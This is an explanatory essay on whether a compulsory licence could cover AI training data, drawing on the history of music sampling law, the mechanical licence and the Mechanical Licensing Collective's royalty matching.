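# Compulsory Licensing for AI Training Data: What the Music Industry's History Shows

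## Covers, samples and training copies: three uses of other people's work

A compulsory licence, also called a statutory licence, lets anyone who meets the law's conditions and pays a set royalty use a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The best-known example in the United States dates from the Copyright Act of 1909 and lets musicians record songs that other people wrote. No such licence covers reusing part of someone's recording, so musicians need permission from the owner, who may refuse or set any price.

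Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video on request, now use other people's work on a far larger scale. They train their systems on copies of books, articles, songs and pictures, much of it under copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, reports that some people warn that requiring licences would severely hold back the technology, because nobody could obtain them for so many works, while others expect unlicensed training to erode the incomes of the writers, musicians and artists whose work was used.

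### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights, one in the musical work and one in the sound recording. The musical work, also called the composition, is the melody, harmony and words. The sound recording is a particular performance of it on record. Dolly Parton wrote and recorded "I Will Always Love You", and when Whitney Houston recorded it years later, she made a second sound recording of the same musical work. A songwriter or music publisher usually controls the composition, and a record label usually controls the recording. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More* explains to musicians, a user therefore often has to deal with two different owners.

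Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, the right in a recording covers only the actual sounds on the record. A singer who imitates Houston's version exactly in a new recording needs a licence for Parton's composition, but none from Houston's label. Federal law gave recordings no copyright until 1972, as *AI and the Sound of Music* (2024) recounts, so the compulsory licence Congress wrote in 1909 dealt only with compositions.

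### What each act copies

A cover is a new recording of an existing song. Houston's version uses Parton's composition but none of the sound on Parton's record. Listeners recognise the song at once, and the statutory licence more or less guarantees this because it lets the new performer rearrange the music but not change its "basic melody or fundamental character". A dubstep version of "My Heart Will Go On" would probably fall outside the licence, according to the University of Oregon's teaching text *Mechanical Rights*. The licence applies only after the owner has allowed a first recording to go on sale. A cover can take buyers from the original record, but the owner of the song earns a royalty from both.

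A sample is a piece of an existing recording used in a new one. The producer YoungKio took the banjo and other instruments from "34 Ghosts IV" by the band Nine Inch Nails, made a beat from them and offered it in an online store. The rapper Lil Nas X licensed the beat for $30 and added words to make "Old Town Road". Because a sample contains part of the composition as well as the recording, the owners of both copyrights may have to agree to its use. Someone who knows the original can usually recognize the sample, unless the producer has altered it heavily.

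Covers and samples differ in more than which copyright they involve, as interpolation shows. In an interpolation, a musician re-records part of an old composition inside a new song, as Ariana Grande did with Rodgers and Hammerstein's "My Favorite Things" in "7 Rings". The musician copies no recording, but the owner of the composition can still refuse permission. US law gives musicians a right to perform an old song again, but not to build a new song out of it. By that test, AI training is closer to sampling than to covers, because developers want their models to produce new material rather than new renditions of the works in the dataset.

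Training involves far more copying than either musical practice, and much less of it reaches the audience. The developer first downloads the works, moves them between storage systems, converts their formats and filters out what is unsuitable, then loads the dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. For text, the training software has the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, where the adjustment makes "people" a little more probable after "there are few". Repeated over an enormous number of passages, these adjustments give the model a general command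 of language. Models for images and music learn from examples in broadly the same way.

The number of works used in AI training has no parallel in music. Rightsify, a music licensing company, told the Copyright Office that 1,000 songs might be enough for a rudimentary music model but that a commercially viable one would need at least a million. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion reported using two billion pairs of images and captions. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) quotes a court filing by Suno, which generates songs from written requests, stating that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, excluding those behind paywalls and passwords.

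People disagree about whether any of these works remain inside the model. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the weights of Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image collection behind them takes up about 80,000. No method of compression could fit the whole collection into that space, but a model can still memorise part of what it is trained on. Researchers found that one language model had memorised at least 1% of its training set of more than 200 million documents. Music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic listed 500 cases in which a plain request for the lyrics of a well-known song returned a nearly identical copy. OpenAI calls such copying rare and unintended. Both positions can be true, because a model can hold a few works almost word for word and keep only faint statistical traces of the rest.

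| | Cover | Sample | Training copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user copies | The composition; all the sounds are new | A piece of the recording, with whatever part of the composition it contains | Whole works, several times over, in a dataset that developers use to adjust the model's parameters |
| Can people recognise the work in the product? | Yes, as the same song | Usually, if they know the source | Seldom for any one work; sometimes the model reproduces a memorised work nearly verbatim |
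| Works used in one product | One composition | Usually one or a few recordings | Up to millions or billions |
| Can the product compete with the works used? | Yes, with earlier recordings of the song, though the song's owner earns a royalty | Somewhat; a new track rarely replaces the old one | Yes, with whole classes of work, because the model can produce more of the same kind in any quantity |

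The comparison with covers and samples is weakest on competition. A cover of Parton's song competes with her own record, but whoever releases it pays her. A music generator may compete a little with every song in its training data, including songs that left no audible trace in its output. A royalty that depends on detecting a borrowed song in the output would not cover most of this competition.

### Consent or a set price

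Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished two kinds of legal rule by who sets the price. Under a property rule, which governs sampling, anyone who wants something must buy it from its holder in a voluntary deal, and the holder can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, which governs covers, anyone may take it by paying a value that a public body has set, even if the holder would have asked for more.

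The usual reason for taking away owners' veto is that bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the person who wants to carry it out, and each of ten owners can block it. Each owner would accept 5, so royalties of 50 would satisfy them all and leave a gain of 50 to share. But each owner knows the project can't proceed without their consent, and asks for 15. The total is 150, which is more than the project is worth, so it doesn't go ahead and nobody gets anything. The owners don't have to be very greedy for this to happen, since an equal split of the full 100 would have given them 10 each. Refusing consent that a project depends on, or demanding an outsized price for it, is called holdout.

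The project can fail even if the owners are honest. If each of the ten asks for 5, but finding an owner, bargaining and writing the contract costs 6 each time, royalties come to 50 and transaction costs to 60. The total is 110, so the project fails again.

Calabresi and Melamed discussed a similar case, in which a town wants to turn land owned by 1,000 people into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, and the townspeople value the park at $10 million, so the park should go ahead. It will not if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 each. If a public body sets the price and imposes it, the owners can no longer hold out. This also saves money only if the official valuation costs less than bargaining, and someone still has to find the owners to pay them.

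A set price can also let a project go ahead when the owners' losses exceed its value. If the price for the ten owners in the earlier example is fixed at 6 each, the user pays 60 and keeps 40, and each owner, who would have accepted 5, gains 1. But if one of them is a novelist who hates the idea of machine imitation and would not have sold for less than 60, the owners' minimum prices total 105, more than the 100 the project is worth. The user still pays 60 and proceeds, leaving the novelist 54 worse off. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledged that the same problem arises with land, where an owner who asks for more than the neighbours accepted may be bluffing or may be attached to the place, and an official cannot easily tell which.

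Scholars still disagree about how much weight bargaining failures deserve. An article from the Cato Institute describes the extent of such blocking in intellectual property as "highly disputed". A review in the online law journal Jotwell argues that lawmakers should choose between the two rules mainly for their effect on investment before any deal, which for copyright means whether people will keep making works, and should care less about the cost of the deals themselves. People can also bargain around either rule. Lemley's *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) recounts how the legal scholar Robert Merges had shown owners bargaining away their vetoes when it was profitable. Similarly, a musician and a publisher can agree on a different royalty for a cover, but both know that the musician can always fall back on the statutory rate.

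For AI training, the case for a compulsory licence rests mainly on transaction costs rather than holdout. The ten-owner example fits a track built from ten samples, where losing one may spoil the track, but a developer with a million songs can usually drop one without any noticeable effect. There is some evidence that developers can do without far more. Researchers from Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3% of the number used for Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. A single novelist or songwriter therefore has little power to hold up a model, though a company that controls a large share of all commercial recordings may have much more. The cost of finding and dealing with every owner grows with the number of owners, even if all of them are willing to license.

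### Whether training needs a licence at all

Music already has both of the arrangements to choose between. The law could require developers to negotiate consent before they train on a work, as musicians must for samples, or a statute could let them train without consent as long as they pay, as it does for covers. Developers need either kind of licence only if the law does not already allow training without one.

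In the United States, whether a developer needs a licence to train AI on copyrighted work depends mostly on fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. They decide case by case and have only begun to apply the test to AI. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, assembling a training set clearly involves the owner's right of reproduction, so a developer without a licence or a defence such as fair use may infringe.

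European Union law has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access, and owners cannot opt out. Others, including companies, may do the same unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance in a machine-readable file on a website, in which case they need permission. The prevailing view in Europe is that these exceptions cover generative AI. Stober and Dornis disagree, arguing that data mining extracts knowledge from works, while generative training aims to produce more things like them. If they are right, European developers need licences for much more than the works whose owners have opted out. Japan's law, among the most permissive in the world, lets people copy works for purposes other than enjoying their expression, though lawyers there still debate how far this extends to generative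 models.

Where a copyright exception applies, owners have no legal claim to payment for the training itself unless the legislature creates one. Some developers buy material anyway, because its quality is reliable or their competitors cannot get it.

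## How a sample is cleared

Sampling, like AI training, spread before anyone knew whether it needed a licence. Congress has never passed a law on it. The rules musicians now follow came from a handful of court cases and from the contracts that record labels rewrote to avoid more lawsuits.

### Sampling before the lawsuits

Disc jockeys in dance clubs began mixing pieces of different records together in the early 1980s, and rap producers soon did the same in the studio. Willey (2014), in *A Call For Change in Copyright Law*, writes that affordable sampling keyboards came on the market from 1984. These keyboards held up to 12 seconds of sound, which producers cut up, looped and layered. Public Enemy and the Beastie Boys built albums out of hundreds of such pieces. Bagdade (1992), in *Digital Sound Sampling*, cites a count of 180 recordings by 120 artists that sampled the funk band Parliament-Funkadelic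 and its offshoots.

Producers took many of these pieces without asking. When they did ask, an owner might let them use a short or unrecognisable fragment for free, though most wanted at least a token payment to show that samplers needed a licence. A flat fee was much more common. Early on, this was $500 or $1,000, according to the law firm McPherson LLP's *Pick Me Pick Me The New Copyright Lottery*. If a producer had taken a lot, or had released the record before asking, the owner might insist on a royalty for each copy sold. Some lawyers told their clients not to ask, because a musician who was refused and sampled anyway had infringed knowingly, and a court could award higher damages for that.

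The big record companies could hear their old recordings in other people's songs, but they had reasons not to object. They were also selling new albums full of samples, and a victory in court would have helped other owners sue the companies' own artists. The few disputes that reached the courts, including two with the Beastie Boys, settled before trial. No judge ruled on whether sampling infringed copyright until December 1991.

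### Four court cases

In March 1991 the rapper Biz Markie recorded "Alone Again" over a loop of the first eight bars of "Alone Again (Naturally)", a 1972 hit by the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan. Markie's lawyer sent O'Sullivan a tape and asked for permission. The record company, a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Records, released the album before the two sides had agreed. O'Sullivan then refused, and the company that held his copyright sued.

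Judge Kevin Duffy of the federal trial court in Manhattan decided *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc.* (1991) on December 17, and began his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal." The defendants admitted sampling the record, so he treated ownership of the copyrights as the only real question. He counted their request for permission against them, reasoning that nobody offers to pay for material unless someone owns it. He granted a preliminary injunction and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges. Warner had to recall thousands of albums, and within two weeks the defendants had agreed to a payment that sources described to the Los Angeles Times (1992) as "substantial."

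The decision had little legal weight, because a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts and Duffy never discussed fair use or how much a musician might safely take. But labels immediately began requiring artists to list every sample and clear it before release, and added clauses to recording contracts that made artists responsible for anything unlicensed. In the same week, another company sued over an eight-beat drum break, a kind of sample that producers usually hadn't cleared.

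Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave musicians a narrow defence in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had written a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and offered the publisher credit and a fee, but the publisher refused. The group released the song anyway and sold nearly a quarter of a million copies before the publisher sued. The Court held that a parody can be fair use even if the parodist sells it, and sent the case back to the lower courts to weigh the other factors.

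The justices' reasoning doesn't cover most samples. They said that a parody has to borrow from the work it mocks, but that someone who borrows only to attract attention, or "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh", has a weaker claim to fair use. A producer who loops a bass line because it sounds good is usually not commenting on the record it came from. Fair use is also hard to rely on in advance. 2 Live Crew released their song in 1989 and waited about five years to learn that it might be lawful.

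In 2001 a group of related companies with rights in music by George Clinton and others sued about 800 defendants on nearly 500 counts of unlicensed sampling. The trial court split the complaint into 476 separate cases. One became the Sixth Circuit's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), which concerned two seconds of guitar from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam". The producers of a rap song had lowered the clip's pitch and looped it, and the song had appeared in a film. The trial judge thought that even a listener who knew Clinton's work would not recognise the guitar without being told. He dismissed the claim under the de minimis rule, by which courts ignore trivial copying.

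The appeals judges reversed him. Federal law lets anyone imitate a recording so long as the new one consists "entirely" of newly made sounds, and the judges concluded that a recording with any copied sound in it must infringe. Their rule was "Get a license or do not sample." They thought a clear rule would cost the music industry less than lawsuits, and noted that nobody samples by accident. They also thought the rule would do little harm to creativity, because a musician who likes a riff can play it again in the studio. In their view this also limits the price, since no label can charge more for a sample than re-creating it would cost.

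The same case shows why a musician needs both owners' consent. Bridgeport, which controlled the composition, had licensed the sample in 1998, so its claim over this song failed. Its sister company Westbound, which claimed to own the recording, had not licensed the sample and could continue its suit.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). The owner of a dance track called "Love Break" accused Madonna's producer of copying a single horn chord, 0.23 seconds long, into her song "Vogue". If he did, he also changed its key, shortened it and covered it with effects. The majority held that this would not infringe either copyright, because an average audience would not recognise the source. Even the owner's expert had at first misidentified which horn parts the producer had copied.

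The Ninth Circuit also found a mistake in the Sixth Circuit's logic. The law says that a wholly new recording does not infringe, but this does not imply that every recording with even a little copied sound does. Congress's report on the 1976 Act described infringement as reproducing all or "any substantial portion" of the sounds. One of the three judges dissented and would have followed *Bridgeport*.

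The two appeals courts therefore apply opposite rules to the same fragment. The Sixth Circuit covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, including Nashville's music industry, while the Ninth covers California. According to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*, the Supreme Court had not settled the question as of 2026. Most trial courts free to choose had rejected the Sixth Circuit's stricter rule even before 2016. But a label that sells a record nationwide may have to defend it in Tennessee, so the cautious course is still to clear every sample. The Ninth Circuit's rule would not save much money, because it exempts only samples that listeners fail to recognise, and producers often choose a sample because people know it.

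### Clearing a sample, step by step

For *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola (2011) interviewed more than 100 musicians, lawyers, managers and others about sampling, and they described the clearance system that had grown up around these cases. Clearing a sample starts with finding the owners of the recording and the composition. Both rights may have changed hands several times since the record came out, and even an owner who answers may struggle to prove that nobody else has a share. *How to Clear a Sample* (2026), a guide from the music distributor Symphonic, covers the terms that follow. Elsewhere, Symphonic warns that some songwriters never registered their songs properly and that others have died, and it expects most musicians to hire a lawyer.

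Sampling a record that itself contains samples requires more permissions. Public Enemy's "Fight the Power" has 20 samples. Anyone who wants to sample it needs permission from the group's label, its publisher and the publishers of the 20 other songs, as McLeod explained in an interview excerpted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*. The rapper Jay-Z used less than two seconds of another rapper's voice in "Takeover" and, according to Willey, also had to license the samples in the rest of that rapper's record, though none of them can be heard in his. Alan Lomax, who collected folk songs during the Depression, received a songwriting credit on "Takeover".

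Next the producer sends the owners the new song. The clearance specialist Danny Rubin told McLeod and DiCola that most owners want to hear how a musician has used their work before they agree. An answer can take months, because sample requests are a low priority for labels. Independent musicians tend to wait longest, since they don't know the people who make these decisions.

The sampler and the owners then discuss payment. The simplest arrangement is a flat fee, often called a buyout, which leaves the sampler with full ownership of the new recording. Prices rose quickly once owners saw what samples were worth. Public Enemy's producer Hank Shocklee, in an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *Public Enemy's history of copyright in hip hop* (2004), remembered buyouts starting at about $1,500 in the late 1980s and climbing to $7,500. Owners then added "rollover" terms, which require the fee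 to be paid again each time a set number of copies is sold. If a $7,500 fee rolls over every 100,000 copies, the makers of a record that sells two million copies owe $150,000 for that one sample.

Publishers now usually take a share of the new song's copyright, generally 15% to 50%. Labels usually take an advance of $2,000 to $15,000, plus 2 to 7 cents for each copy sold, according to McPherson LLP. Symphonic puts the label's fee at $2,000 to $10,000, plus a royalty of 3% to 10%. Some deals give the owner of the sampled song much more. Sting reportedly received 85% of the royalties from Juice WRLD's "Lucid Dreams", which sampled his "Shape of My Heart" (Cuene, *The State of Sampling*, 2023).

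Advances are hardest on small releases. If a musician pays a label a $7,500 advance against a royalty of 5 cents a copy, the advance covers the first 150,000 copies. A musician who sells only 10,000 copies would owe $500 at that rate, but normally can't get the other $7,000 back.

Owners may also demand "most favoured nation" treatment, a promise that no other owner on the same track will get better terms. If another owner later negotiates a higher share, everyone with the clause gets the same increase. Owners can then sign early without worrying that a tougher negotiator will do better, but every concession becomes more expensive for the sampler.

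Once the parties agree, they put in writing what the musician may use, who gets paid and where the new song may appear. The last point can matter decades later. De La Soul's *3 Feet High and Rising* came out in 1989, but no streaming service carried it until 2023, because many of its samples remained uncleared.

If an owner refuses or asks too much, the producer can hire musicians to play the passage again, which is a kind of interpolation called a replay. The producer then no longer has to negotiate with the label, but still needs permission from the composition's owner. The Sixth Circuit's argument that replays keep prices down therefore applies only to recordings, and even there producers dispute it. Shocklee said that a guitar taken from a record hits harder than one played fresh in the studio, because the original engineers had already compressed and equalised the sound. The producer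 can instead remove the sample, but McPherson LLP warns that by that stage it may be so hard to separate from the rest of the music that the label has to drop the song, even one it expected to be a hit.

### Why the price varies so much

The price of a sample depends on its length, its importance to the new song, and when the musician asks for permission. Suppose a sample would make a track worth $3,000 more than the next best sound the musician could use. Before recording begins, the musician will pay up to $3,000 for it. Once the album is finished, removing the sample might cost $20,000 in studio time and release delays, so the owner could ask for as much as $23,000. After release, the musician also faces damages and a recall. This is the holdout problem from the ten-owner example, made worse because the musician finished the song first.

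Asking for permission early is difficult because owners want to hear the song before they agree, so the musician has to do much of the work before learning the price. Stopping to clear each sound during recording is also impractical if every reply takes weeks.

Fame raises the price too. When a star asks to use a sample, the owner can expect higher sales and knows that a tour and advertising deals may depend on the release date. The rapper A$AP Rocky said publicly that sample clearances were disrupting his album *Don't Be Dumb*, which came out in January 2026 after a rollout of about three years and went to number one. Yoon's *The "Veto Power" of Fragments* treats it as a case of owners holding up a whole project over small pieces of sound, though leaks also contributed to the delay. Owners have less leverage over unknown musicians, but these musicians may pay more than they would with the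 right contacts, and many can't pay an advance at all.

The number of samples matters because every sample adds two negotiations, and any of them can fail after the musician has paid for the others. It also matters because the owners' shares all come out of the same income.

Suppose a song contains three samples, each from a different publisher. Each publisher takes its percentage from the new song's whole publishing income, and no contract limits the total. The first two settle for 25% each, with most favoured nation clauses that raise their share to match any higher share another sampled publisher gets. If the third holds out for 40% and gets it, the first two also rise to 40%, and the three shares add up to 120% of the income.

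| | Share agreed at first | Share once the clauses apply |
|---|---|---|
| First sample's publisher | 25% | 40% |
| Second sample's publisher | 25% | 40% |
| Third sample's publisher | 40% | 40% |
| Left for the new song's writers | 10% | −20% |

Every share in the table falls within the normal range of 15% to 50%. Even without the clauses, the writers of the new words would keep only a tenth of the publishing income. The clauses raise the publishers' total to 120%, so one publisher has to accept less or the producer has to cut a sample. Two samples at 50% each would also leave the new writers with nothing. The labels' royalties are additional and come out of the recording income.

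### Pricing two classic albums

McLeod and DiCola estimated what this system would have done to two albums from before clearance became routine, Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989). They priced each sample at the going rates when they wrote their book. Public Enemy's album would have lost $4.47 on each copy and the Beastie Boys' $7.87. *Paul's Boutique* had sold about 2.5 million copies, so its total loss would have been nearly $20 million. They concluded that nobody could release either record commercially under the later rules.

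The royalties explain the size of the loss. On an album with 100 samples, labels charging 7 cents each would collect $7 a copy before any publisher received anything. At 2 cents each, they would still collect $2. Selling more copies would not help, because the royalties grow with sales. A flat fee of $10,000, by contrast, comes to less than half a cent a copy when spread over 2.5 million copies.

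The estimate assumes that the musicians cleared every sample before release. They would probably have paid more if they had waited, so the figures are low in that respect. But they may also be too high, because an owner who insists on the usual price for one of 100 samples gets nothing if the album never comes out, and some owners might have accepted less. Willey, who wants to let musicians use up to seven seconds of any recording for free, accepts that nobody can predict the true cost accurately.

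McLeod pointed out that the Beastie Boys paid to clear many of the samples on *Paul's Boutique* in 1989, when owners didn't yet see much value in them and charged little. Later, the price of permission ruled out an album like it at least as much as the need to ask did.

### The case for asking permission

Many musicians want a say in what happens to their work, whatever the fee. Willey understands why they would want to keep their music out of a project whose message they reject. In Europe and Latin America, authors have "moral rights" and can object to a distortion of their work that would harm their reputation. American copyright law gives musicians no comparable protection, so refusing a licence is one of the few ways they can prevent a use they dislike. A set price would not help them, just as it did not help the novelist in the earlier example who would not have sold for less than 60.

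But the refusal often comes from a company rather than the musician. Artists signed to major labels usually don't own their recordings, so a company may turn down or overprice a sample that the artist would happily have allowed. George Clinton is one of the most sampled musicians in the world, and interest from younger artists brought some of his out-of-print albums back into the shops. He thinks clearance could be "done real cheap with no lawsuits".

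Negotiation also lets the price fit the use. M.C. Hammer built "U Can't Touch This" on the riff from Rick James's "Super Freak", and James reportedly received half of the songwriters' royalties from record sales. He also got a writing credit and a share of the song's Grammy award. A fixed fee per second of sampled sound would have priced that riff the same as a barely audible snare drum of the same length.

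Session musicians also have an interest in strict sampling rules. When a producer samples a recording instead of hiring a drummer, a drummer loses work. The Sixth Circuit noted that studio musicians and their union favoured its reading of the law. But the licence fee goes to the copyright owner, who may not be the musician who played. Producers have repeatedly sampled Clyde Stubblefield's drumming on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", but he was not paid for those samples.

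The *Bridgeport* judges wrote that labels and artists knew enough to simplify this process themselves by drawing up a fixed schedule of fees, if they chose to. More than twenty years later, Symphonic still advises musicians to negotiate the fee, royalty and publishing share for each sample.

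## How the mechanical licence works

In 1909, Congress set a fee for using compositions. A musician who pays it gets a mechanical licence, which permits them to reproduce and distribute someone else's song in recordings and now also in downloads and streams.

### Piano rolls and the fear of a monopoly

Until the early twentieth century, songwriters and publishers earned most of their money from sheet music, which generally sold for 10 cents a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* recounts how player pianos and phonograph records changed this. The holes in a player piano's paper roll determine which keys move, and a manufacturer could turn one printed score into thousands of rolls. Publishers argued that each roll was a copy of the song, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *White-Smith Music Publishing v. Apollo* (1908) because people could not "see and read"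 the music in a roll.

Congress overrode that decision the next year. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave owners the exclusive right to make and distribute "mechanical" reproductions of their songs, which is where the licence gets its name. But Congress had heard that the Aeolian Company, which made player pianos, was trying to buy exclusive rights from publishers. If Aeolian held those rights for most popular songs, it could keep every other manufacturer from selling rolls of them. Congress therefore added the first compulsory licence in US copyright law, which let competitors make their own rolls and records of a song for 2 cents a copy.

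The danger was that one piano-roll manufacturer would buy up exclusive rights to songs and use them against its competitors. This differed from the bargaining failures that economists usually cite, because roll makers could find the publishers and no songwriter was holding up a larger project.

Owners also gave up less in 1909 than it might seem, because after *White-Smith* they could neither stop a roll maker nor charge one. The Act gave them a new royalty. A compulsory licence for AI training would likewise give writers and artists new income if American courts decided that training is fair use, but it would take away their right to refuse if the courts decided the opposite.

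In 1961 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, proposed abolishing the licence. Publishers and composers would have regained their veto, but they ultimately opposed the change because they worried it would disrupt the industry, and they accepted a higher royalty instead. By the time Congress rewrote the law in 1976, people were arguing mainly about the size of the royalty, according to a House committee report reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Scope of exclusive rights in nondramatic musical works*.

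### Recording someone else's song

The licence is now in section 115 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. A band can use it to put another writer's song on a vinyl record only if the song's owner has already allowed a first release. A songwriter with an unreleased song can therefore still choose who records it first, or decide that nobody will.

The band has to make its own recording. The House committee thought musicians needed some freedom to rearrange a song but did not want it "perverted, distorted, or travestied", so the band can't change the song's basic melody or fundamental character. The band also can't claim a copyright in its arrangement unless the song's copyright owner agrees.

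The band must send the owner a notice before it distributes any records, and no later than 30 days after making them. If the Copyright Office's records do not give the owner's name and address, the band can file the notice with the Office instead. If it does neither, it has no compulsory licence and is infringing unless the owner has agreed to the use.

The band must pay royalties by the 20th of each month, with a sworn statement. It must also provide a fuller statement every year, certified by an accountant. The band pays for records it has parted with, but not for unsold stock. If it misses a payment, the owner can send a warning, and the licence ends unless the band pays within 30 days.

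Owners must also be identified in the Copyright Office's public records before they can collect royalties on physical records under the compulsory licence, and they get nothing for copies distributed before then. A songwriter who never registers may therefore earn nothing from a legal cover.

Labels often avoided this procedure. An album of twelve covers requires twelve notices and twelve sets of monthly accounts for as long as it sells. The Harry Fox Agency, which the National Music Publishers' Association set up in 1927, offered simpler licences, which largely followed section 115 but let labels report quarterly instead of monthly. By 2015 the agency represented more than 48,000 publishers. Some publishers also issued licences directly.

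These contracts were voluntary, but labels had no reason to pay much more than the statutory royalty they could fall back on. Owners sometimes accepted less in exchange for other terms.

### Why this failed for streaming

Congress extended the licence to digital deliveries in 1995. A record label could get a licence for a song and pass it on to an online store, so the store did not have to deal with publishers. The law was less clear about whether streaming needed a mechanical licence. The Copyright Office took up the question in 2001 and concluded in 2008 that streaming services could use section 115 for the copies they keep on their servers and the ones they make while delivering music. The services also need separate licences to perform the compositions publicly.

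Song-by-song notices suited a label choosing a dozen songs for an album, but a streaming service wants to offer almost every recording. The label that supplies a recording may not know who owns the composition. One song can have several writers, each with a different publisher, and companies routinely release music before everyone has agreed on the ownership shares.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Music Modernization Act* (2018), a report on the bill of that name, found that no reliable public database linked recordings to compositions. A difference in the spelling or even the punctuation of a song's title could prevent a match. Music companies began trying to build a shared Global Repertoire Database in 2008, but the project failed because of its cost and disputes over who would own the data. Many companies saw their ownership records as a competitive advantage.

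The committee thought song-by-song licensing also hurt obscure musicians. If arranging a licence costs more than a song will earn, a service has no reason to license the song. The songwriter then gets nothing, and listeners who want the song may turn to piracy.

Music services streamed many songs without finding their owners. Several songwriters and publishers sued, claiming that the services had made little effort to locate and pay them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018). Because courts can award damages for each infringed work, a service missing ownership records for thousands of songs could owe a large sum.

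### One licence for every song

The House of Representatives passed the Music Modernization Act by 415 votes to 0 in April 2018, and it became law that October. It replaced song-by-song notices for streaming with a blanket licence, which covers every song eligible for the compulsory licence. Congress also limited streaming services' liability after January 1, 2018, if they searched for missing owners and paid what they owed. The Copyright Office had earlier suggested letting publishers opt out of a blanket system, but Congress did not include an opt-out.

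Publishers and songwriters received a new legal standard for setting royalties and an organisation, funded by the services, to collect them. That organisation, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), is a Nashville nonprofit that began operating the licence in January 2021. Ten of its fourteen voting board members represent music publishers, and the other four are songwriters. Hollabaugh (2026) reported in *U.S. Register Of Copyrights Continues Designation Of The MLC As Statutory Mechanical* that the Register of Copyrights renewed the MLC's role in June 2026.

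A service now sends a single notice to the MLC, which can reject it only on grounds listed in the law. Services and publishers may still make direct deals, which replace the blanket licence for the songs they cover. By March 2026, 63 services were using the blanket licence, according to The MLC's *Annual Report 2025*. A service that stops paying can lose the licence, as Napster did. Vinyl records and CDs remain under the older song-by-song procedure.

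### From a stream to a payment

If someone in Ohio streamed a song on March 10, 2025, the service had until May 15 (45 days after the end of the month) to report its March streams and pay the royalties. The report had to name each recording and its artist and give its number of plays. It also had to include any information the service had received about the songwriters, publishers and standard identification codes.

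The service owes one total for all the compositions it streamed. This total is then divided according to the number of plays, according to the University of Oregon's teaching text. Before the MLC can pay anyone, it must identify the composition in each recording. Its software first searches a database that now covers more than 54 million songs. If the software finds no match, staff research the recording by hand, and colleagues check their matches. The MLC puts the remaining recordings online, where songwriters and publishers can search for their own work and propose matches for staff to verify.

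On June 13, 2025, the MLC sent out the royalties for March. If a song had two writers with equal shares and only one had claimed a share, the MLC could pay that half and had to hold the rest. If a writer has a publisher, the publisher pays the writer under their contract. The MLC searches again each month, using newly registered songs, and pays any royalties it can then match.

For streams and downloads in 2025, the first search matched 84.5% of the money to a song. Later searches raised this to 88.6% by March 2026. The average for all usage since 2021 was 91.9%, and it passed 92% the following month, according to The MLC's *April 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026). But a match does not guarantee payment, because The MLC may know which song someone played without knowing who owns all of it. The table shows what happened to the $3.5 billion in royalties that services reported for 2021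 to 2024.

| Royalties for 2021–2024 usage, in $ millions | After each year's regular payouts | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed, including songs under direct deals | 2,760.2 | 3,020.1 |
| No song matched to the recording | 415.7 | 253.3 |
| Song matched, but ownership share unclaimed | 284.3 | 203.8 |
| On hold, for instance during a dispute | 37.1 | 20.1 |
| Total | 3,497.3 | 3,497.3 |

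The MLC had still not distributed about 14% of this money. Its match rates are percentages of royalties rather than recordings, so a hit counts for far more than a rarely played song. By the end of 2025, the MLC had shared data on more than 6.6 million unmatched recordings with independent music distributors. When the Copyright Office renewed the MLC's role, it recommended that the MLC improve how it discloses its match rates, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation as the statutory mechanical*.

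### Money without an owner

The MLC also inherited a backlog of royalties that streaming services had accumulated since 2007 for songs whose owners they couldn't identify. The new law gave the services the chance to hand this money over in 2021, and the first 20 transferred $424,384,787, as Music Ally's *MLC reveals $424.4m of unmatched US streaming royalties* reported. After another service joined and judges settled the royalty rates for some of those years, the total came to about $397 million. By June 2026 the MLC had paid out $237 million, or 59.6%, leaving about $161 million unpaid.

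The MLC must hold unmatched royalties for at least three years, with interest. After that, the law requires it to divide them among the copyright owners it has identified, in proportion to how much people used their music. If $100 million remains and one publisher's songs account for 20% of the usage, that publisher gets $20 million and must pass at least half to its songwriters. The MLC has not yet made any such payments but plans to start in 2027.

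This gives large publishers an awkward financial interest in royalties going unmatched. In 2014 the three biggest controlled more than 60% of the market, and with similar shares they would receive most of the money the MLC can't match. A committee with equal numbers of songwriters and copyright owners writes the policy for dividing that money, but the publisher-dominated board has to approve it.

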